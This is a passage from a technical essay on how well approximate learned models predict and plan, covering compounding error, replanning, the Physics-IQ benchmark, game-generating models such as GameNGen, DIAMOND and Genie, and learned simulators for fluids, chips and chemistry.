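In a chaotic system, if a model already adds less error than the measurements do, perfecting the model barely extends how far ahead it can predict usefully. Measuring the system again helps much more. Suppose a broom is balanced upright on a hand, and the error in its predicted tilt doubles every fifth of a second. Over two seconds without a new measurement, the error grows about a thousandfold. If a camera measures the tilt fifty times a second, the error grows by only 7% between measurements.

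A learned model has to keep track of the tilt for this to work. A network that compresses camera images into a short summary may omit the tilt while it is tiny, even though it will soon be the most important feature. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) proposes an extra training task to prevent this, in which a second network must infer every action in a sequence from only the first and last summaries.

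### Looking again and predicting less

Engineers call the camera's method model predictive control. Wang and colleagues' gridworld planner worked the same way. It carried out only the first action of its best plan, then observed the real state and planned again. Each observation removes the error that has built up in the predicted state.

Replanning does not correct the model, however. If a model of a car has left and right reversed, every new plan will steer the wrong way. Replanning also does not help when the first action does the damage, because the next measurement comes too late.

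The same idea works in training. An agent that learns from imaginary experience could pick 200 states from its record of real experience and roll its model forward five steps from each. This would give it 1,000 imaginary steps, none more than five steps from a real state. If it instead rolled the model forward 1,000 steps from one real state, most of those steps would begin from states that the model had already got wrong. Michael Janner and colleagues built a method that uses short rollouts in 2019, and *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) cites it among the earlier ways of limiting compounding error. Because each rollout stops after a few steps, the agent also needs an estimate of what the final state is worth. The rollouts can start only from states in the record.

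A model can also skip the intermediate steps and predict a plan's final reward directly. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) compares choosing between plans this way with simulating each plan step by step. Simulating a plan of *H* steps can put the probabilities of the final states off by up to *H* times the error of a single step. Predicting the reward directly avoids this compounding, but the model must learn from final rewards instead of transitions. A record of a thousand attempts of 50 steps each contains 50,000 transitions but only a thousand final rewards.

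### How a planner exploits a model's mistakes

The discussion so far assumes a fixed plan. Prediction errors do more harm when a planner searches for the plan with the highest predicted value, because it tends to pick plans whose value the model overestimates, as Yu and colleagues warned.

Suppose a thousand plans are each worth 10 and one better plan is worth 12. The model predicts the better plan's value correctly. Its predictions for the others are right on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of those thousand predictions will be about 13.2, so the planner will almost certainly choose a plan worth 10. With only five ordinary plans, the chance of this mistake would be about one in nine. Comparing more plans with the same model can therefore lead to a worse choice, even though the model's average error has not changed.

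This can happen even when errors aren't random. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang, 2018) describes a grid where an agent must pass through the only gate in a row of obstacles to reach a reward. Hitting an obstacle ends the attempt. A model that leaves out the gate is wrong about only one action in one place, but it is useless because none of its plans reaches the reward. A model that also puts a gate where there is an obstacle is wrong in only two places, but the planner sends the agent into that obstacle. In the worst case, the agent has to try the obstacles one by one, as it would with no model.

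Jiang's remedy is to use the planner to find the model's errors. The agent follows the model's best plan in the real environment and compares the reward with the prediction. If the reward falls short, the agent collects data along the same route, corrects the model there, and plans again. If, after every partial correction, the model still predicts at least as much reward as the real environment can give, the number of real trials depends on the number of errors in the model, not on the size of the environment. Jiang also proved that a learner that cannot alternate between the model and the real environment has no comparable guarantee. The method therefore suits a robot that can safely collide with things, but it would not help the leader in Lee's example, who cannot test a plan for an invasion and then revise it.

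When trials are dangerous, designers can lower the score of any plan that relies on uncertain predictions. A common method is to train several networks on the same data, each from a different random start. Their predictions usually agree except where examples are scarce. The planner subtracts a multiple of their disagreement from the predicted reward, which keeps it from choosing a plan just because one network's prediction is too high.

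Kearns and Singh used a stricter rule. Their program counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Its model merges all states without enough trials into a single trap that gives no reward and has no exit. A plan that still scores well must get its reward in familiar states, and it will do about as well or better in reality. The program can also reverse the rule and reward only reaching the trap, which gives it a fast route to unfamiliar states. Kearns and Singh proved that there is always either a nearly optimal plan that stays among the familiar states or a plan with a good chance of reaching an unfamiliar one.

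Penalties steer the agent away from good options as well as bad ones when it has no data on either. Disagreement between networks is also an imperfect sign of error. If hardly any training examples show the agent picking up a key, the networks may all predict that it never does.

### A planner that failed with a perfect simulator

Alrasheed and colleagues tested how far ahead a learned model remains useful for planning, using sixteen simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. Existing image and video networks turned each camera view into a summary, and a smaller network learned to predict how the arm's actions would change it. The planner usually looked five steps ahead and favoured the actions whose predicted results came closest to a target image. An expert program needed 16 to 53 steps to finish the tasks.

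With a five-step rollout, the learned models could reliably distinguish the expert's actions from random ones only when the target was five to ten steps away. A prediction network 81 times larger predicted more accurately but did not extend this range. When the simulator itself, which predicts every result exactly, replaced the learned model, the planner succeeded 92% of the time with targets five steps away and 41% of the time with targets twenty steps away. The learned model's success rate at twenty steps was 40%.

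The failure remained even with perfect prediction, so it came from how the planner scored its options. The scoring works only if good actions always bring the scene closer to the target, but an arm may first have to move around an object to grasp it. If the rollout stops long before reaching the target, good and bad plans can also end up about equally far from it.

The researchers then let the planner use the learned model to carry out whole tasks, with these results:

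| How the planner worked | Success |
|---|---|
| Five-step rollouts, no new observations | 23% |
| Five-step rollouts, replanning after each action | 30% |
| Thirty-step rollouts, no new observations | 36% |
| Thirty-step rollouts, replanning after each action | 52% |
| Five-step rollouts, replanning, with subgoals five steps ahead | 76% |

Replanning added sixteen points when the rollout was long enough to reach the goal, but only seven when it was too short. Longer rollouts helped even though errors had more time to compound. They needed six times as much computation, but the thirty-step planner still reached 47% when computation was held equal. These results qualify the advice to keep rollouts short, which works when the agent can estimate the value of the last predicted state well, because distance to a picture of the goal is a poor estimate of that value.

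Accuracy mattered more once the targets were close. At five steps, planning succeeded 92% of the time with the exact simulator and 76% with the learned model. In an earlier test, an untrained network given nearby subgoals succeeded less than 1% of the time. But the subgoals came from an expert's solution to the same episode, so a planner that needs them can only repeat what somebody has already done.

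The learned model worked better for choosing among proposals from another network, one that turns images and instructions directly into actions. When Alrasheed and colleagues had the model choose among eight of these proposals, again with the help of subgoals, success rose from 65% to 77%. A short list of sensible proposals also gives a planner fewer chances to pick a plan that the model overrates. On tasks with new objects or movements, success stayed near zero because none of the proposals was good.

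### Predicting further ahead in less detail

A model might produce its own subgoals if it could make both rough long-range predictions and detailed short-range ones. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) tested a design of this kind, which builds on Yann LeCun's proposal to predict summaries instead of images. The team includes LeCun and other researchers from his company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs).

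H-JEPA stacks several models. The lowest predicts one short step at a time, and each higher model's steps are twice as long as those of the model below. Every level learns its own summary. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, the higher summaries kept the robot's position but lost the pose of its legs, which changes too fast to predict far ahead. To plan, the top level works out a coarse route to the goal. The first predicted state on that route becomes the subgoal for the level below, and so on down to the lowest level, which chooses the movements.

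In the maze, a single-level model reached the goal 18% of the time. Two levels raised this to 39% and three to 73%, with less computation for planning, but success fell to 63% with four. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that used the same time scales but shared one summary across all levels. The three-level H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as this version, so both the longer steps and the loss of detail seem to have helped.

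The 73% figure comes from only one simulated maze with a fixed camera. The researchers also used recordings of real robots, but no robot carried out the plans. They only measured how closely each planned path followed a human operator's path. On these recordings, a model trained purely to predict scored zero at first, because the network kept the background, which was easiest to predict, and discarded information about the robot. The researchers had to add a training task that made the network recover the robot's actions from successive summaries.

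Extra levels also need longer recordings. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, a two-level model matched or beat a single-level one, but a three-level model did badly. Zhang and colleagues think the training data is the likely cause. Many episodes were too short for the higher levels, so the three-level model could use only 58% as many transitions as the single-level model, and the four-level model only 14%.

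*WARP-JEPA* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. It leaves such models unchanged and improves the planner by training networks to propose plans. With four levels, success in the maze rose from 62% to as much as 89%, but success in Push-T was still below 1%.

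## What does computer graphics show about approximate models?

Training examples rarely run short in computer graphics, because a program that renders one picture can render as many more as a network needs. The successes of rough models in graphics, which people often cite to argue that such models are good enough, depend partly on this supply and partly on viewers overlooking small mistakes.

### Calculating a picture

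To draw a realistic room, a program has to work out how much light reaches the camera from every visible point. James Kajiya published the standard formula, the rendering equation, in 1986:

L_out = L_emitted + ∫ f · L_in · cos θ dω

L_out is the light that leaves a point towards the camera. L_emitted is the light the point gives off itself, which is zero unless the point is on something like a lamp. The integral, ∫, adds up the light arriving from every direction ω. For each direction, L_in is the amount that arrives, f is how strongly the surface reflects it towards the camera, and cos θ accounts for light spreading over a larger area when it strikes at a slant.

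L_in is hard to compute because the light arriving at a point on the wall has come from some other point, perhaps on the floor, where the program has to solve the same equation. If it followed 100 directions from each surface through five reflections, it would have to trace 10 billion paths for a single pixel. Instead, it traces a random sample of paths, choosing one direction at each surface, and averages the light they carry.

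Random samples produce noise. Suppose half the paths from a pixel end at a lamp and return a brightness of 1, while the other half return 0. The true brightness is 0.5, but an average of 100 random paths is typically off by 0.05, which makes the picture grainy. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of paths, so reducing it tenfold, to 0.005, takes a hundred times as many paths, or 10,000. For a high-definition frame of about two million pixels, that means 20 billion paths instead of 200 million.

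### Removing the noise with a network

A faster method is to stop rendering early and let a neural network, called a denoiser, remove the grain. To train one, a programmer might render a scene with 10 paths per pixel and then again with 10,000, which leaves about 32 times less noise. The network receives the noisy picture, often together with the colour, distance and orientation of the surface at each pixel, which the renderer has already computed. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its output and the 10,000-path picture. After training on enough pairs, the network can clean up scenes that nobody has rendered with 10,000 paths per pixel.

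This works because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. On an evenly lit wall, averaging 100 neighbouring pixels reduces the noise as much as tracing 100 times as many paths. Averaging across the edge of a shadow would blur it, so the network has to learn where averaging is safe. But if none of the paths hits a small bright reflection, the noisy picture contains no trace of it, and the network will probably leave it out.

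Such mistakes are manageable, mostly because of the renderer. If the denoiser handles glass badly, a programmer can render more scenes with glass and retrain the denoiser. Anyone who doubts a frame can check it by tracing more paths. The renderer also calculates new light for each frame, so a mistake in one frame need not spoil the next, whereas in a rollout it can.

### Games without a game program

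A learned game engine generates each frame from its own earlier frames, so its mistakes can build up. An ordinary game program updates the state of the game according to written rules and then draws the result, many times a second. In *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024) replaced both steps in DOOM, a 1993 shooting game, with a neural network.

Researchers first trained an agent to play DOOM and recorded it from its earliest random moves onwards. They then trained a network called GameNGen on 70 million examples from the recordings. GameNGen uses the last 64 frames and key presses, a little over three seconds of play, to generate the next frame at 320 × 240 pixels. It ran at 20 frames a second on one of Google's AI chips, fast enough for people to play.

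When GameNGen received the real preceding frames, its prediction of the next frame was typically off by about 3.4% of the brightness range. This error, which the paper reports as a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 29.4 decibels, is similar to that of a heavily compressed JPEG. When it ran on its own output, it often diverged from the real game after a few steps, mostly because small differences in the player's speed added up.

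Ten people compared short clips of GameNGen with clips of the real game and picked out the real one 58% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With clips taken after five to ten minutes of continuous play, they did no better than guessing. The researchers, who knew GameNGen's weaknesses, could often tell the difference within seconds. GameNGen was therefore good at producing something that looked like DOOM, even though it was poor at predicting how a particular game would continue.

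Part of the model's stability came from its training, in which Valevski and colleagues added random noise to the earlier frames so that the network learned to repair flaws in its input. Without this noise, picture quality collapsed after 10 to 20 frames. However, repairing the picture does not correct the player's position.

The recordings also limited what GameNGen could learn. Valevski and colleagues compared the version trained on the agent's play with one trained on random key presses. They tested both on recordings of people playing, three seconds into a rollout. Near the start of the game, the two versions had similar typical errors, at 9% and 10%. At a middle distance, which random play rarely reaches, the error was 10% for the version trained on the agent's play and 15% for the other. Even the agent left parts of the game unexplored, and GameNGen behaves wrongly there. GameNGen also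 learned a false connection between firing and enemies. The agent usually fired when an enemy was present, so if a player keeps firing at nothing, GameNGen may make an enemy appear.

GameNGen's errors might not bother a viewer, but an agent trained inside it could learn that shooting creates enemies. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) applied a stricter test to 26 Atari games. Its system, DIAMOND, trains an agent entirely inside a learned model and then scores the agent in the real game. The agent could take only 100,000 actions in the real version of each game, about two hours of human play, while Atari agents usually get 50 million. The model's frames were just 64 × 64 pixels.

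DIAMOND averaged 1.46 across 26 games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score. A few very high scores pull that average up. DIAMOND beat the human score in 11 of the games, and it scored 114 points in Private Eye, where the human scored 69,571.

In the game Asterix, an older learned model called IRIS sometimes turned an enemy into a reward from one frame to the next. Only a few pixels changed, but a player has to avoid enemies and collect rewards, so in the terms used for the gridworld, the total error was small and the decision-relevant error was large. Alonso and colleagues saw no such switches in DIAMOND's frames, and the agent trained in DIAMOND scored 3,699 points against 854 for the one trained in IRIS. They think the better picture is the likely reason for the higher score.

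GameNGen and DIAMOND are both diffusion models, which learn much as a rendering denoiser does. During training, DIAMOND's network receives a recorded frame with noise added, along with the earlier frames and actions, and learns to recover the clean frame. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise and removes it in three steps. With only one step, the opponent in the game Boxing was blurry because the network averaged over all the places he might go. With several steps, the network produces a sharp image of him in one of those places. A renderer's noisy picture has one correct clean version, whereas a game may have several possible next frames, so a frame's sharpness is no evidence that it shows what will happen.

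Alonso and colleagues also trained their model on 87 hours of people playing Counter-Strike, a more complex shooting game, on a single map. It generated frames of 56 × 30 pixels, which a second network enlarged to 280 × 150. Players could move around in the model for hundreds of frames, but they could jump again in mid-air, which the real game does not allow. People seldom try this, so the recordings had too few examples for the model to learn that a second jump does nothing. The model was also more likely to go wrong in parts of the map that players rarely visit.

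### The Genie models

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate worlds from a description, so there is usually no original game to compare them with. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, an interviewee explains that no game engine runs in the background and that "when the model is doing a good job, it looks realistic."

Genie 3, announced in August 2025, lets a user move around a generated world at a resolution of 720p and 24 frames a second, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*. Each frame has twelve times as many pixels as one of GameNGen's. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* reports that the model generates each new frame using up to a minute of earlier ones. Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledged that Genie 3 could not reproduce real places with perfect geographic accuracy, often produced legible text only when the user supplied the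 words, and supported only a few minutes of interaction.

Google DeepMind released Genie 4 to a small group of testers on 27 October 2026. Genie 4 adds sound and speaking characters, and users can change the weather or add objects by typing while the world is running. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page gives no resolution or frame rate, and it repeats the earlier limits on real places, text and duration almost word for word. It also says that details can drift and objects may not persist, especially in long sessions, after several complicated edits or when the user moves around a scene. Interactions between several independent characters remain difficult to model.

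Sources differ on how long a Genie 4 session can last. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of its predecessor, Genie 3. Google DeepMind gives "a few minutes" for both models. The doubling may refer to the public version of Genie 3, which Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026), in *Project Genie*, introduced with a limit of 60 seconds per world.

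Many of the Genie 4 demonstrations have no correct answer. One shows a landscape in which the river, the grass and the sky are all stained glass, and nobody can check how such a river should flow. In another, a robot arm drips liquid into a laboratory plate and sets off tiny electric sparks, because the prompt asks for sparks. The video is useful to a film-maker, but a chemist would want to know whether the liquid would really produce sparks.

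The same problem affects a robotics example on the page. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new general-purpose model, writes a plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. If the captions specify what should happen next, a video of the plan working is weak evidence that a real robot could carry it out.

### Comparing generated video with filmed experiments

Testing whether realistic generated video also predicts correctly requires footage of what actually happens. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 experiments with solid objects, fluids, light, heat and magnets. In one, a row of dominoes falls with a rubber duck standing in the middle. They filmed each experiment twice from each of three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. A video model receives the first three seconds,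 or only the last frame of them if it cannot take more, and has to generate the next five. Most of the models also received a written description that did not reveal the outcome.

Their test, Physics-IQ, compares the generated video with the real one in four ways: where things move, where and when they move, where and how much they move, and how far the pixels differ. The areas of movement in two takes of the same experiment overlapped by only 68% on average, so Motamed and colleagues set the agreement between takes at 100 points. VideoPoet, the best of the eight models, reached an overlap of 20% and a combined score of 29.5 points.

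They also measured realism by showing another AI model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, pairs of real and generated videos and asking which was generated. OpenAI's Sora was the most convincing, since Gemini identified its videos only 55.6% of the time, but Sora also had the lowest physics score, at 10 points. In one video from another model, Runway Gen 3, each frame looks fine but the sequence is impossible, because a burning match touches water and a candle appears from nowhere and catches fire.

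Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physics across the eight models. With so few models, only a correlation stronger than about 0.7 would have been significant, so the result does not show that the two are unrelated. Sora's low score also came partly from cuts between camera angles, which the test penalizes heavily. The candle is better evidence because it shows directly that a convincing picture can contain a false prediction.

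Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, later found faults in the test itself. Of the 198 videos used for scoring, 69 had unclear or wrong descriptions, and 59 contained movement that had nothing to do with the experiment. They corrected both, changed the scoring and tested six newer models from a single starting frame:

| Model | Original descriptions | Clearer descriptions |
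|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.7 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 23.3 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2, April 2026 | 15.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 23.8 | 25.3 |

Sora 2 gained nearly 11 points from clearer instructions, largely because it moved the camera less. Part of the score therefore measures how well a model follows instructions. A single run of Sora 2 from October 2025 had scored 40.6 with the original descriptions, higher than anything in the table. Rädsch and colleagues confirmed that the score later dropped but did not explain why.

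The models have improved modestly. Under the original scoring and descriptions, the best score for a model working from a single frame rose from 22.8 points in the first study to 35.4 in the second, or 42.8 if the October run of Sora 2 counts. The models are better at predicting where something will move than when. Grok, which scored highest with clearer descriptions, got 52.7 for location alone but 21.4 for location and timing together. Neither study tested a Genie model.

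A generated video can lose points for showing a different outcome that was also possible, so a low score does not always mean bad physics. Filmed experiments also cannot show whether a model has learned a physical law or memorized similar videos, so other researchers test this with controlled experiments.

### Tolerance, unlimited data and known rules

Nobody has measured exactly how much each of these contributes to the success in graphics, but their roles differ between systems. In rendering, most of the success comes from known rules. A denoiser starts from a calculation that is already right on average, so it does not have to learn how light behaves. The same rules produce its training data, which are unlimited only because people could write the rules down.

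As *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out, DOOM likewise supplied the rules and states in GameNGen's training data. GameNGen shows that a network can imitate a program from a very large number of examples. It is much weaker evidence that a network could learn how something works when nobody has a program for it and measurements are few.

General video models have a great deal of training data, but no program that can supply the right answer for any scene on request. Their pictures are convincing, but on Physics-IQ they score about a quarter to a third of what a second recording of the same experiment would. This gap suggests that much of their apparent success depends on viewers tolerating errors, although the test's flaws make the size of the gap uncertain.

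DIAMOND's agents were scored in the real games, so tolerance does not explain their results. These results are the best evidence here that a rough model can be good enough for decisions, at least in some simple games. But after each round of training, DIAMOND could also use its improved agent to collect new examples from the real game and correct the model. The Counter-Strike model had only a fixed set of recordings, with no way to collect new examples of the mid-air jump.

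## What do learned models of simulated physics show?

Physics simulators, like renderers, can produce training data on demand. Engineers use them to test wings and engines before building them, and a surrogate, a model trained to imitate a simulator, is useful if it gives nearly the same answers in less time. Anyone can check a surrogate against its simulator, so its errors are easier to measure than those of a model trained on the real world.

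### How a surrogate replaces a simulator

Most simulators calculate change in small steps. Suppose a program simulates the ball falling from the table in steps of a fiftieth of a second, and moves the ball during each step at the speed it had when the step began. Because the ball is speeding up, that speed is always slightly too low, and after 0.4 seconds the program puts the ball about 4 centimetres too high. Steps a tenth as long reduce the error to 4 millimetres but need ten times as many calculations.

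Simulating fluids takes far more computation, because the simulator has to track quantities such as pressure and velocity in every cell of a grid. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions multiplies their number by eight. Many methods then also need time steps half as long to stay stable, so they need sixteen times as much computation. With cells a tenth as wide, they would need 10,000 times as much.

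*The Well* (Ohana, McCabe and colleagues, 2024) describes the gap that surrogates are meant to fill between fine simulations, which may be more accurate than the job requires, and coarse ones, which take less compute but may miss the features that matter. To make a surrogate, an engineer runs the simulator many times from different starting conditions, saves snapshots at regular intervals and trains a network to predict each snapshot from the ones before it. For a new case, the network replaces the simulator and produces a rollout. The network can be fast partly because one of its steps may cover many of the simulator's.

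If one simulation takes ten hours and a surrogate needs a thousand of them for training, the training data takes 10,000 hours to produce. The surrogate saves time overall only if people then use it for more than a thousand new cases. Surrogates therefore suit repetitive work, such as comparing many thousands of wing shapes.

### Learning how water and sand move

*Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks* (Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues, 2020) describes a surrogate that could simulate water, sand and a sticky material called goop. The surrogate represents a material as thousands of particles. For each particle, a network turns the last five velocities and the type of material into a list of 128 numbers. The program then links every pair of particles closer together than a fixed distance, and attaches the two particles' relative position to each link.

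Next comes message passing. In each round, the network updates a particle's 128 numbers using those of the particles linked to it. After one round the numbers reflect only the immediate neighbours, and after ten rounds they can reflect particles ten links away. A final network turns each particle's numbers into an acceleration, and an ordinary written rule does the rest, with time measured in steps:

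new velocity = old velocity + acceleration

new position = old position + new velocity

The program then recalculates the links from the new positions and repeats the procedure. Because the network receives only relative positions, what it learns about water in one corner of a container also applies in the others.

The researchers typically trained the network on 1,000 simulated runs of 300 to 2,000 steps each, and only to predict one step ahead. To keep long rollouts stable, they added small random errors to the velocities during training and taught the network to correct for them, much as GameNGen's developers later did with frames. A moderate amount of this noise gave the best rollouts but made single-step predictions worse, so choosing between versions by their one-step error would have meant picking a worse one for long predictions.

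For three-dimensional water, the typical error in a particle's position was about 0.01% of the container's width after one step and averaged about 10% over rollouts of 800 steps. For sand, it was 0.004% after one step and 2.4% over 350 steps. Water's chaotic motion tends to amplify small errors, while friction limits them in sand by bringing the grains to rest. An error of 10% is too large to predict where a particular drop will go. Yet the researchers found it hard to tell from a single video whether the model or the simulator had made it, and the predicted splash may still be accurate enough to show whether the container will overflow.

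The model also worked on scenes much larger than those it had learned from. After training on water with up to about 2,500 particles, it ran for 5,000 steps in a space with 32 times the area and ended with 85,000 particles. In another test with a continuous inflow of water, the result looked similar to the simulator's. The network calculates everything from small neighbourhoods of particles, and the neighbourhoods in these scenes resembled those in the training data. Similarly, a model trained on loose and stiff granular materials could predict how materials in between would behave.

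The model was no faster than the simulators it had learned from, and Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues left speeding it up to future work. Their paper is therefore evidence that a network can imitate a simulator, but it doesn't show that a network should replace one.

### One step ahead and thirty steps ahead

The Well is a 15-terabyte collection of simulations for training and testing more general surrogates. Its 16 datasets range from sound waves to exploding stars, but some contain few runs. The collection has 10,000 runs of colliding shock waves in a gas, but only 29 of the outer layers of a red supergiant star and eight of the aftermath of a collision between neutron stars. High-quality simulations can take months on a supercomputer.

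Ohana and colleagues trained four standard networks on each system for up to 12 hours on one chip. They divided the error by the natural variation of the quantity being predicted, so a model that always predicts the average scores 1. For six of the systems, the table gives results for the network with the lowest error one step ahead.

| Simulated system | One step | Steps 6–12 | Steps 13–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
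| Sound scattering off a corrugated surface | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Shallow water flowing over a globe | 0.003 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Sound in a maze | 0.015 | 0.78 | 1.13 |
| Outer layers of a red supergiant | 0.027 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Self-propelled particles in a fluid | 0.047 | 2.11 | 2.71 |
| Fluid heated from below | 0.22 | over 10 | over 10 |

Between steps 13 and 30, even the best of the four networks scored above 1, which is worse than predicting the plain average, in 11 of the 16 tests with results. A prediction that scores slightly above 1 can still look realistic. A believable flow unrelated to the true one would score about 1.4. A score over 10 means the prediction no longer resembles any possible flow.

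The columns are not strictly comparable, because the one-step tests began at every stage of a simulation and the rollouts began only at its start. The researchers also used settings that a scientist might try first, not the best methods available, so better models may well stay accurate for longer. Even so, the maze has a smaller one-step error than the supergiant but a much larger error later, so a low one-step error is a poor guide to accuracy at the thirtieth step. In a simulation of hot and cold gas mixing, the networks continued to predict the large patterns long after they got the fine detail wrong, so they may still be useful to anyone who needs only the large patterns.

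### Faster than which simulator?

A surrogate less accurate than its simulator must be faster to be useful, and many papers report speedups of a hundred or a thousand times. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined what such papers compared their speed with. They searched for all papers up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow, or related equations, and compared the speed of their method with that of a standard simulator. Of the 82 they found, 76 claimed to beat the standard method.

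They applied two rules to these 76 papers. A fair comparison must be made at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a simulator also runs faster if its user accepts a less accurate answer. The simulator must also use an efficient method for the problem. The comparison broke at least one rule in 60 papers (79%), was doubtful in two and was fair in 14. The papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

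McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons using stronger standard simulators, which outperformed the networks in seven. In one case, a network had seemed a thousand times faster than a simulator on a grid of 64 × 64 cells. Compared with another standard method that needed only 7 × 7 cells, the network was only seven times faster. In another case, a network reported to be 12 times faster turned out to be between 35 and 500 times slower.

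They also found signs that researchers tend not to publish failures. One well-known type of network, which learns from the equations instead of a simulator's output, is much slower than standard methods at this kind of problem. In a sample of 60 papers about it, only 8% mentioned relative speed or computing requirements in the abstract, compared with 80% of the 76 papers that claimed an advantage.

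The ten repeated cases were mostly well-known papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, which standard methods handle especially well, so the seven losses may not be typical. The review also left out weather, solid materials and quantum mechanics. But the reviewers gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure, so the 79% is more likely too low than too high for the papers they covered.

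Their criticism weakens the idea that a good enough rough model had to be learned. Where people know the equations, they can often get a fast approximation by solving them less precisely, with no training data. The criticism does not weaken the claim that a rough model can be good enough, since a grid of 49 cells is very rough and it matched the network's accuracy.

### Three seconds instead of three hours

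The Nvidia calculation that anonymousaisafety cited in 2022 predicts how far the voltage falls as current passes through a chip's wiring. If the voltage falls too far in part of the chip, the circuits there may switch too slowly and produce errors. *Introduction to AI for Chip Design* (Ren, 2024), a presentation by Nvidia's director of design automation research, gives the same times and 94% accuracy as anonymousaisafety.

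The 3 seconds cover only running the network. Halepete, in a 2022 keynote on chip design at Nvidia, said the calculation takes 18 minutes when it includes preparing the network's input, which makes it ten times faster than the commercial tool rather than 3,600 times. Both speakers credit a system called MAVIREC, and *MAVIREC* (2020) also reports a tenfold speedup over industrial tools, with an error of 4 millivolts. Ren does not explain what the 94% measures. The comparison would also break McGreivy and Hakim's first rule if the commercial tool could run faster at lower accuracy.

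A tenfold speedup is still valuable while a design keeps changing. An engineer comparing 20 versions of a layout would need 60 hours with the slow tool. The fast tool would take six hours, plus three more to check the best version with the slow one.

An error of 4 millivolts matters more when the predicted voltage drop is close to the most the circuit can tolerate. If that limit is 80 millivolts and the model predicts 50, the slow tool would almost certainly confirm that the circuit is safe, but if the model predicts 78, the engineer needs to run the slow tool to find out. As anonymousaisafety argued, engineers should check the final design with the slow tool whatever the model predicts.

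MAVIREC was designed for the related task of searching a hundred thousand cycles of a chip's activity for those likely to cause the worst drops. An engineer can then run the slow tool on this short list. The slow tool will correct any drop the model has overestimated, after one unnecessary run, but a dangerous cycle may never reach the list if the model underestimates its drop. The MAVIREC paper reports that the model found trouble spots that industrial tools had missed, but a fast filter also needs to be tested on the cases it leaves out.

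### Learning the forces between atoms

Chemists have more to gain from surrogates because their calculations are slow. The forces between atoms depend on how electrons behave, which can be calculated exactly only for the smallest systems. Chemists usually approximate it with density functional theory (DFT). The computing time for DFT grows with roughly the cube of the number of electrons, so doubling the size of a molecule makes the calculation take about eight times as long. Simulating a billionth of a second of a molecule's motion may require calculating the forces a million times.

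A learned interatomic potential is a surrogate for DFT that predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms from each atom's element and position. The force on an atom follows from how much the energy changes when that atom moves slightly. Many of these potentials are neural networks that pass messages between neighbouring atoms, much as the water model does between particles.

Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*, published more than 140 million DFT calculations for training such networks. The calculations cover 83 elements and systems of up to 350 atoms. They took 6.6 billion hours of processor time, or about 45 hours each, mostly on Meta servers that would otherwise have been idle.

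Chemists usually want energies to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole. At room temperature, an error of that size changes the predicted ratio between two forms of a molecule about fivefold. One of the strongest models trained on the data is a version of UMA, a family of general-purpose models for atoms that *UMA* (2025) introduced. Its average error was 0.06 kilocalories per mole when comparing the shapes a flexible molecule can take, which changes the ratio by about 11%. The error was 0.55 for adding or removing a proton and 3.15 for adding or removing an electron. It was 7.73 for changing how the electrons' spins line up, which matters in many metal compounds. An error that large can make the predicted ratio wrong by a factor of several hundred thousand.

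More data helped, but slowly. Training one network on the full set, which has 35 times as much data as a subset of 4 million calculations, reduced its error on the spin test by less than a third, from 9.9 to 7.0. Levine and colleagues think that reducing the remaining error will require networks that represent charge and spin better, not just larger ones.

The networks were also less accurate at long distances. Most of them link only atoms within a fixed range, often about 6 ångströms, or a few atoms' width. This is enough for splashing water, where particles push on their neighbours, but electric charges attract and repel each other over much longer distances. When one small network predicted how the energy changes as molecules move apart, its average error was 0.5 within that range and 4.5 beyond it. A newer UMA model reduced the long-range error to 0.74, so this weakness seems fixable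 through better design.

Levine and colleagues also deliberately left some kinds of chemistry out of the training data. It included proteins and metal compounds, but no proteins containing metals. The UMA model's average error in total energy on these proteins was 1.27, about the same as its 1.38 on a general test with unfamiliar chemical formulas. As with the skyscraper, the new case consisted of familiar parts. The error was higher, at 2.09, for metal compounds whose structures came from laboratory crystals instead of from a program that assembles molecules.

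All these errors measure how far predictions are from DFT's results, not from the real values. DFT has many versions, and *UMA* notes that earlier datasets were hard to combine because they used different ones. Levine and colleagues chose one of the most accurate versions for a wide range of problems, and the only methods that consistently beat it would have required too much computation. If this version overestimates the energy needed for some reaction by 2 kilocalories per mole, a network that learned perfectly from all 140 million calculations would overestimate it by the same amount. The usual test would not reveal the error, because the calculations held back for testing also contain it.

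Even this enormous dataset lacks the information needed to correct the 2-kilocalorie error. Another hundred million DFT calculations would teach the network to imitate DFT more closely, but would not bring its prediction closer to the true energy of that reaction. That would take a laboratory measurement or a more accurate calculation, which is too slow to repeat millions of times.

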